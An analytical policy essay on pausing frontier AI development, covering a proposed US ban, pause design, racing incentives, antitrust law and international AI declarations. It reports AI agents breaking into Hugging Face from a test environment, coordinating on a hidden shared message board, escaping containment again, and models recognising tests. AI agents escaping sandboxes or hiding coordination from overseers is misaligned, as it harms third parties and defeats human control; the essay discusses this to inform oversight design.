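### The proposed US ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to take the decision to pause away from companies. Their bill, announced on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), would permanently ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent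 AI Development* (2026). The bill has not become law.

The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is not a pause, since nothing would end it. Its definition is also very broad, covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale.

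The temporary pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is easier to check than scientific consensus, but it depends on politics, and Congress could leave the agency without money or staff for years. But the pause would also give developers a strong interest, which they lack now, in getting the regulator started quickly.

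### The argument for pausing

The argument has three premises: some harms cannot be undone after release, time allows fixes, and delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

A developer can repair most everyday faults after release, such as bad advice or a filter that blocks too much. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as the US government forced Anthropic to do in June 2026, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Withdrawal doesn't undo what users have already done with the model, such as stealing data or learning how to make a pathogen.

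A pause is useful only if someone knows what to do with the time. Project Glasswing's partners had flaws to patch. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Constantin, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work. Alignment is harder because researchers have no complete list of faults to work through and may need the stronger model to find them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

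Whether a delay costs less than the harm it prevents depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a harm would cost $300 billion, which is within Amodei's range for AI agents taking over much of the internet. If a six-week delay cuts the chance of that harm from 3% to 2%, the expected saving is 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if the lost benefits are less than $500 million a week. If the delay cuts the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even figure falls to $50 million a week. Estimates of the reduction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the case for delay is much stronger when the delay is short and the harm is very large.

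A pause can lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI research is on course to cure a disease that kills 1,000 people a week, a pause that delays the cure by six weeks would lead to 6,000 more deaths. A delay at one company would lead to far fewer, because scientists could keep using existing models and other companies' new ones. An indefinite worldwide moratorium could lead to many more.

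The people who decide whether to pause do not bear all the consequences. A company that pauses loses sales, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so companies left to themselves will tend to pause too little. A regulator may pause too much, because voters will blame it for a disaster but will rarely notice when a pause delays a cure.

### Competitors who continue

If a competitor carries on, a pause may prevent less harm while setting the developer back just as much. Suppose the leading developer stops for three months and the next is two months behind. The new capability then arrives two months later than it would have, and the third month of the pause adds no further delay. If the developer that pauses was not in the lead, the pause does not delay the capability.

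American companies' lead over Chinese models also limits how far they could slow down together. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He has warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. It is several times longer than a six-week delay, but too short for the year or two that Amodei would like, unless China slowed down too.

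The objection about competitors is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own conduct. If a company's agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping the agents prevents that harm whatever competitors do. A developer that cites the race in such a case is in effect arguing that its market position matters more than the victims.

### Pauses that nobody can end

A pause with only an end date ends even if nobody has solved the problem. If the pause instead depends only on meeting a condition, it may never end, particularly if the condition is vague or an opponent of the technology has to certify that it has been met. A developer that certifies its own success can weaken the standard and end the pause too soon.

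A better design would combine a stated condition, a review date, and someone other than the developer to judge the result. In Anthropic's case, for example, METR could test the next model's security in January against criteria the company had published in December. If the company failed, the pause would continue for a fixed period before another test. If the criteria proved impossible to meet or irrelevant, the review would be the time to change them publicly and explain why.

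### The July incident as a test

Delaying or staging a release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during internal testing, so the break-in is a hard case for most of these proposals. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models had been using what amounted to a shared message board for months of training, which OpenAI discovered only after the break-in.

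A pause in internal use could have worked if one of the warning signs OpenAI missed had triggered it in time. But it is hard to choose a trigger that responds to such signs without constantly stopping work. The first pass of Anthropic's search through its transcripts produced about 2.3 million flags for each real incident, and no company could halt its research at every flag.

A pause rule could halt a narrower set of runs and require stronger evidence. For instance, if a company confirmed that a test environment had connected to a system outside it, the company might stop every run of that type until someone had found and closed the route. It would lose some days of cybersecurity testing but could continue everything else. The rule would also require someone with the authority to stop a run and no stake in its deadline.

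Stopping all internal use would also stop safety testing, since evaluators have to run a model to find out whether it is safe. A pause therefore needs an exception for tests, but the July incident began in such a test. The exception would have to require that tests run on computers with no route to the internet, and someone would have to check that they did. Anthropic's own incidents happened because a partner had got this wrong.

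Anthropic now also limits internal use, though for a different purpose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. This gives people time to study the model before using it to build its successor. Nolan reports that Amodei wants an industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's trial is about a sixth to a quarter as long. It would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, which were in training and evaluation at the time.

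Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. This is better than a check at release, but the behaviour behind the July incident developed over months of training, so an assessment on the first day would probably have missed it. Only monitoring throughout training, with the authority to stop it, fits this case well.

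### Pledges and releases since September

On 12 September, the heads of four leading companies, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

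At the Security Council eleven days later, Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had by then released new models since their September statements. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, 69 days after version 5.1. On 29 November, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, although Hassabis had called Amodei's essay the right path.

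These releases don't prove that either company broke a promise. Both had said they would slow down if they recognized a threat, and they may have judged that these models posed none. The models were also probably far along when the executives spoke. But a pledge like this is compatible with almost any series of releases, including one in which the companies never slow down.

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November was more specific. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, confirms the halt in general release, and Constantin reports that it had delayed some launches. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial". The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News, so investors did not seem to mind. This is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than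 two weeks and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had circulated over the weekend.

In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and release dates are a poor measure of that rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. At that pace, a year with a six-week pause would still contain about 92 weeks of progress at the earlier rate (46 × 2). The pause would probably delay progress by less than six weeks, since staff can improve existing models and prepare the next training run in the meantime.

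To verify that Anthropic had kept its pledge, evaluators with access to internal records could start by comparing the original schedule with the date training actually started. If the company would probably have started in January anyway, it delayed nothing. The evaluators could also check computing logs to make sure that the same training had not begun under another name, and report what the transferred staff had achieved. A second METR estimate in the spring would show whether the overall pace had fallen, which matters more than any single date.

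To check a conditional pledge such as Altman's, outsiders would need a record of decisions. OpenAI could publish the conditions under which it would slow down and report each time it considered them, including the times it went ahead. To support his claim about a past delay, it would have to name the model, its original release date, the reason for the delay and what changed before release.

In October, Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The training delay is due to end the same month. If the framework specifies the security and alignment results the company requires before it starts training a new model, METR could check the company's decision against those requirements.

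## Why some lab leaders ask for government oversight

Anthropic can decide for itself when to train its next model, but its chief executive wants a law that would limit him. The heads of three competing companies have also endorsed a slower pace. The usual explanation is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so someone has to slow all of them. Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their lead.

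### From the July letter to the Security Council

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Other published totals range from 1,134 to 1,224, presumably because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

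In a letter, 1,134 AI staff asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

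On 12 September, Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the devotion with which the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

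Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, then made more specific requests of the US government. According to Berkowitz, she wanted a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow those that prove unsafe to be blocked, and an end to sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China.

Musk had stayed out of earlier industry appeals for a slowdown, but within about an hour he wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed to be worked out. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. None of the replies he quoted included a date, a limit or a rate.

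Eleven days later, Altman asked the Security Council for common international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common tests for misuse and loss of control. Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, warned against responses driven by fear. He had a practical reason to worry, because a rule written in a panic could easily restrict the open models his company hosts.

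### How competition could trap two companies

Suppose that two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The numbers score the outcome for each company, with Firm A's score first:

| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

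If Firm B slows down, Firm A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Firm B races, Firm A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Firm B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Trust does not help, because a firm that is certain its rival will slow down still gets more by racing.

A government can change this result with a penalty. Racing gains a company 1 point whatever its rival does, so a penalty of more than 1 point makes slowing down the better choice if it is sure to be imposed. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. A company in this position could sincerely ask for the penalty, provided its rival faced it too, because both companies would then go from 2 points to 3.

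In a stag hunt, by contrast, each company prefers to slow down if the other does:

| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Firm A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better by slowing down if the other does too, but may race because it fears that the other will. If Firm A believes that Firm B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. That level of confidence is harder to reach with four leading companies. If slowing pays only when all three rivals do it, and each is 80% likely to, the chance that all three will is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

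In a stag hunt, a government mainly needs to reassure the companies. It could publish incident reports, have evaluators confirm each company's plans, or get everyone to start on the same day. Altman and Amodei mostly asked the Council for measures of this kind. A prisoner's dilemma requires measures like Heck's blocking power.

Companies also face the same choice again with every new model, which could let them escape a prisoner's dilemma without a government. Each can slow down for as long as the other does, and go back to racing for good if the other cheats. Cheating then gains a company 1 point once and loses it 1 point in every later round, so a company does better by not cheating if it expects more than one further round on average. But this threat is a weak deterrent if the next round may be the last. If the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently, a cheater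 would have no later rounds in which to lose points, which is a good reason for the employees' concern with automated research in particular.

A government may also be too slow to enforce its rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A regulator that took a year to investigate a violation would be penalising the company for a model several versions old.

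### Can the companies slow down alone?

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote when he signed the July letter that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, so people had to coordinate to slow the race. Bengio told the Council that the race was a choice and that the companies could slow down. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Bengio rather than Gao. He denied that the company was "locked in a race" that forced it into rash decisions, and said it had slowed down unilaterally before.

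OpenAI's conduct gives him some support. In August, it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Berkowitz, but it released the model on 3 September. On 26 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

Neither table explains such pauses, because in both a company that slows down while its rival races gets the worst score. The most likely explanation is that a short pause does a company little harm, while agents loose on other people's computers bring investigations, lawsuits and worried customers. Bengio therefore seems to be right about delays of a few weeks, and competition is a poor excuse for refusing to stop for a month. He is much less clearly right about the extra year or two that Amodei would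 like. Competition is a decent excuse for refusing to stop for a year, because a company that stopped while its rivals carried on could fall several generations behind and lose much of the revenue that pays for its safety research.

Altman's denial also weakens one argument for government oversight, because if OpenAI can slow down whenever it thinks it should, it doesn't need a government to free it from competitive pressure. But he gave the Council a different reason, which would apply even if OpenAI had no competitors. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should involve governments accountable to their people.

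Harm to bystanders is another argument for oversight, and neither table includes their losses. A company might gain 1 point by racing while people who never bought its product lose 20. A government would then have a reason to stop the race even if both companies were content to continue it.

### Bengio's alternative

If the race is a choice, a government can make it illegal to race without evidence of safety. Bengio proposes roughly this, and would require developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it.

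His proposal differs most from Heck's when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Suppose a regulator reviews ten models, and tests show that two are dangerous, five are safe and three are unclear. Eight would reach the public if the law blocks only models shown to be unsafe, but only five would if developers have to show safety. The number of unclear cases will probably grow as models improve, because clean results cannot rule out rare failures and the most capable models are the best at recognising a test.

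Altman partly supported this position at the Council. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* reports that he urged developers not to build systems unless they could adequately assure that the systems would be safe and aligned and that people could monitor them. Bengio's proposal would have outsiders decide what counts as adequate, but in that account Altman didn't tell the Council that they should.

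Requiring developers to prove their models are safe would also change the race between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company might get its 4 points by testing less and reaching the market first. If it can't sell the model until independent experts are satisfied, it gains nothing by skipping the tests, and companies have to compete to produce convincing evidence.

Amodei hopes to get a similar effect without compulsion, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that attract good engineers. An expensive delay may also please recruits, but it gives customers a reason to go elsewhere, so other companies are less likely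 to adopt it.

A developer cannot test a system it has not yet trained, so a safety case before training would have to rely on other evidence, such as results from smaller models, a description of the training method, and checks that the computers have no route to the internet. Experts who reviewed such a case before OpenAI's summer training runs could have asked how the company separated its agents from outside systems and from each other. They could have found the weak barriers even without predicting what the agents would do.

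The harder problem is setting the standard of proof. A standard too strict for any frontier model to pass would turn the licensing system into a ban, while a loose one would give companies an official certificate to cite against critics. Bengio's approach therefore requires governments to agree on tests and pass marks, which they have so far failed to do, and to agree sooner, because no developer could train a model until they did.

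His proposal for compulsory liability insurance would put a price on the remaining risk. If an insurer estimated a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, it would charge at least $100 million a year, and a developer that halved the risk could save about $50 million a year. But insurers usually estimate such chances from past claims, and there are very few for accidents with AI agents. Without government backing, insurers could also hardly cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a takeover of the internet. Insurance looks more useful for accidents like the summer's break-ins than for catastrophes.

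### Rules that favour the leaders

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" well before the September essay. According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so costly that generics never reach the market.

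Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His objection is an argument for more government involvement, whereas Sacks uses the charge of self-interest to argue for less.

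Anthropic says it tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller ones. In a post on X archived by The Code, it cites SB 53, a California law it supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. It also says it has asked the US government to test frontier models more rigorously than others.

Exemptions like these help a smaller company only until it outgrows them, which is about when it becomes a serious competitor. Suppose the required tests cost $25 million per model. Testing one model would take 0.25% of annual revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 5% at a challenger that has just passed $500 million.

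The capture objection is weaker against a limit on the pace of development that applies only to the most capable models. Such a limit slows the leading company while others catch up, so the leader would have little selfish reason to want it. The leader would have more to gain from a limit that slowed every company equally, because that would preserve its lead.

Restrictions on open-weight models deserve the most suspicion, because they would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to Anthropic's products. The Washington Examiner describes them as the first pillar of Amodei's plans. There is a real safety argument for such restrictions, but governments should get their evidence from someone who doesn't sell a competing product.

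Amodei wants Anthropic to stay ahead because, he argues, the race to the top works better when Anthropic leads and has more influence over the other companies. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Most companies consider themselves responsible, and this argument could justify almost any amount of racing by any of them.

### Warnings as marketing, and the resignations

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. On this view, warning that a product might take over the internet also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Amodei gave this reading some support at the Council when he warned of a risk to all humanity and then claimed "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks.

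The warnings may serve as marketing, but they can also cost AI companies money. Fortune reports one critic's complaint that Amodei has fuelled the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Amodei also began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company to promote. Even if the warnings help sell AI, they can still be true. The agents did break into Hugging Face, and METR and the UN's scientific panel, which don't sell AI models, both took the episode seriously.

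The resignations in the autumn are also hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Trent, he said that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

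Resignations from well-paid jobs are better evidence of sincere fear than statements by executives preparing to sell shares. But the resignations also count against the companies. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. If he is right, executives who ask for oversight are partly admitting that they have not done what they could already do on their own.

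On 8 October, Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Their departure would make it harder for the companies to present themselves as careful, but it would also remove the people most likely to object to a dangerous training run or tell an outside evaluator about it. Hubinger's choice to stay makes sense if he can still change decisions from inside, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether he can.

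The resignations also affected the politics. Amodei published his essay three days after Axios interviewed Coxon. Sanders and Casar had just announced their ban, and members of Congress were pressing the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company that expects regulation has good reason to ask for rules it can accept, and its leaders may also sincerely fear what they are building.

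### The antitrust problem

Economists also use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why price-fixing cartels fall apart. Each member gains by undercutting the others, and competition law is meant to preserve that incentive because customers benefit when competitors don't cooperate. To a competition lawyer, an agreement to improve AI models more slowly can look a lot like an agreement to produce less.

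Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification, and an agreement to restrict output may be one of them. This complicates a joint pause, because outsiders can check it only if the companies write down what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The more precisely they do so, the more the document resembles an agreement about when each company will release its products.

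A safety motive may not make such a pact legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade group could not overrule it by arguing that competition was dangerous.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and seek triple damages and a court order (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They say the slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). As of 3 October, no court had certified the case as a class action (Levine,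 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that government mediation would help, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI's work with its two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

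Asking whether a plan is legal should not become the best evidence that it is illegal, since careful companies would then stop asking. Lehane's remark may be more damaging, because it points to weeks of private cooperation. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. The companies could have spent those weeks comparing incident reports, and "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI also both released models soon afterwards, which makes it harder to argue that subscribers lost anything.

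The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts generally protect that kind of lobbying from antitrust claims, even when competitors do it together. A company can also slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November, without breaking the Sherman Act. Companies risk breaking it when they promise each other to slow down and no government has told them to.

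Some senators tried to remove that danger by adding an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, unlike the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

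Companies can consistently request both an exemption and regulation, since they might want permission to coordinate until a law passes. Ferguson still has reason to be wary. If Congress granted the exemption but never passed the regulation, a few companies could together set the pace of AI development with no public body supervising them. An exemption would be easier to defend if it expired after a year or two, covered only listed subjects and required an official to attend the discussions.

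Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks the companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. Sharing reports of a security flaw or agreeing on how to run a test leaves each company free to release whatever it likes, so it carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates.

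Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could also create a legal safe harbour, modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Guidance would be quicker, but it would not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. The companies would be safest if Congress itself set any joint limit on the pace of development, because each would then be obeying a law and would not need a promise from its competitors.

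## Declarations, treaties and what governments have signed

If Congress limited the pace of AI development, the limit would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not a laboratory in Beijing. Covering both would require an international agreement. Governments have so far signed only political declarations on frontier AI testing, which can use the same words as a treaty but are not legally binding.

### What makes a rule binding

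Whether a text between governments is legally binding depends mainly on whether they meant it to be, and the wording usually shows this. Treaties tend to use "shall" and set out how states ratify them and when they take effect. Governments that want to avoid an obligation often say so outright. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers the sharing of testing methods, includes a clause saying that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

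Governments have reason to be careful about what they sign. In 1994, the International Court of Justice ruled that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one.

Suppose governments want a simple rule, that developers must test every frontier model before release. They could adopt it in five forms:

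| Form | Who has a legal duty | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nobody | Criticism, and less trust in the next promise |
| General Assembly resolution | Nobody, except on the UN's internal business | Criticism from states that voted for it |
| Technical standard adopted into national law | Companies active in the countries that adopt it | Fines, or losing the right to sell the model |
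| Treaty | States that ratify it, which then pass laws for companies | Protests, suspended cooperation, or a court case if both sides have accepted the court |
| Security Council decision | All 193 UN members | Sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them |

Declarations have no legal force, so a government that ignores one it has signed risks little more than embarrassment. Signing one could still expose a company to legal action in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice.

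The General Assembly can decide matters inside the UN, which is how it created the scientific panel, but it can only make recommendations to states. Those recommendations sometimes lead to a treaty. In December 2016, the Assembly called for talks on banning nuclear weapons. Seven months later, 122 states adopted a treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Bank capital rules are a technical standard that became law in many countries without a treaty. After the 2008 financial crisis, a committee of central banks and supervisors that meets in Basel agreed that a bank's core capital should equal at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. The committee has no legal power, but the G20 endorsed its rules, and the US and the EU wrote them into their own law. A bank that falls short has to answer to its national supervisor, but a government that adopts a weaker version of the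 rules faces much milder consequences. In 2014, the committee graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", and no penalty followed. Even so, bank regulators have a common minimum to measure banks against, and AI regulators have no equivalent.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and signing is usually just the first step. In the United States, ratification under the Constitution's treaty clause requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. States can also leave a treaty. Finland, which helped launch the September declaration on frontier AI, withdrew from the treaty banning landmines in January 2026.

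A treaty also has to specify how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states. Several have refused, so it is still not in force 30 years later. If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could block it. Without that requirement, the treaty could take effect sooner but might cover neither country.

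The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Although the treaty is binding, it sets no tests for frontier models.

A Security Council decision has the widest reach, but it needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. In 2004, the Council ordered all states to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. Using an AI model to make a biological weapon is therefore already illegal in any country that has complied. A similar decision could order states to make developers test whether their models can help someone make such a weapon. But a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself, so the Council could not punish the United States or China for ignoring the order. In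 practice, it could enforce the rule mainly against countries that have no frontier developers.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a declaration on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council meeting. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre recruited some of the other leaders by text message. Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The quick reply suggests that Carney was enthusiastic, and also that joining committed Canada to very little.

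The declaration had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at launch, including the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

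The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests, each to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
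- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

The operative words are "call for". The leaders do not promise to do anything themselves, although the second request applies to their own governments.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". That reading is generous, because the word "mandatory" appears only once, in the request to companies, where it describes tests that their own safety protocols should include. A company can later drop a test it made mandatory for itself, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. If the leaders wanted parliaments to require the tests, they could have said so in their second request, which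 is addressed to governments.

The leaders cite recent break-ins by AI systems into real-world systems, but a test before release would not have stopped them. The request for independent evaluators with enough access is more useful, because the evaluators could examine how a company runs its tests.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the text, and the leaders ask states only to "explore" it. Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has suggested a similar "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. To convene states, the institution would need its own thresholds and test methods, because a developer that set its own thresholds could avoid a meeting by revising them.

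A meeting also can't stop anything by itself. By the time states met, the model would already exist, and its developer might be about to release it. The states could still use the warning to fix software or protect hospitals, much as Project Glasswing's partners did. An institution that could only call meetings would therefore be of little use unless it called them early, without waiting for certainty.

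### The Paris Declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second signing on 9 November, and this time companies signed alongside governments. States make treaties with each other or with international organisations, so the companies' signatures are another sign that nobody meant this text to be a treaty.

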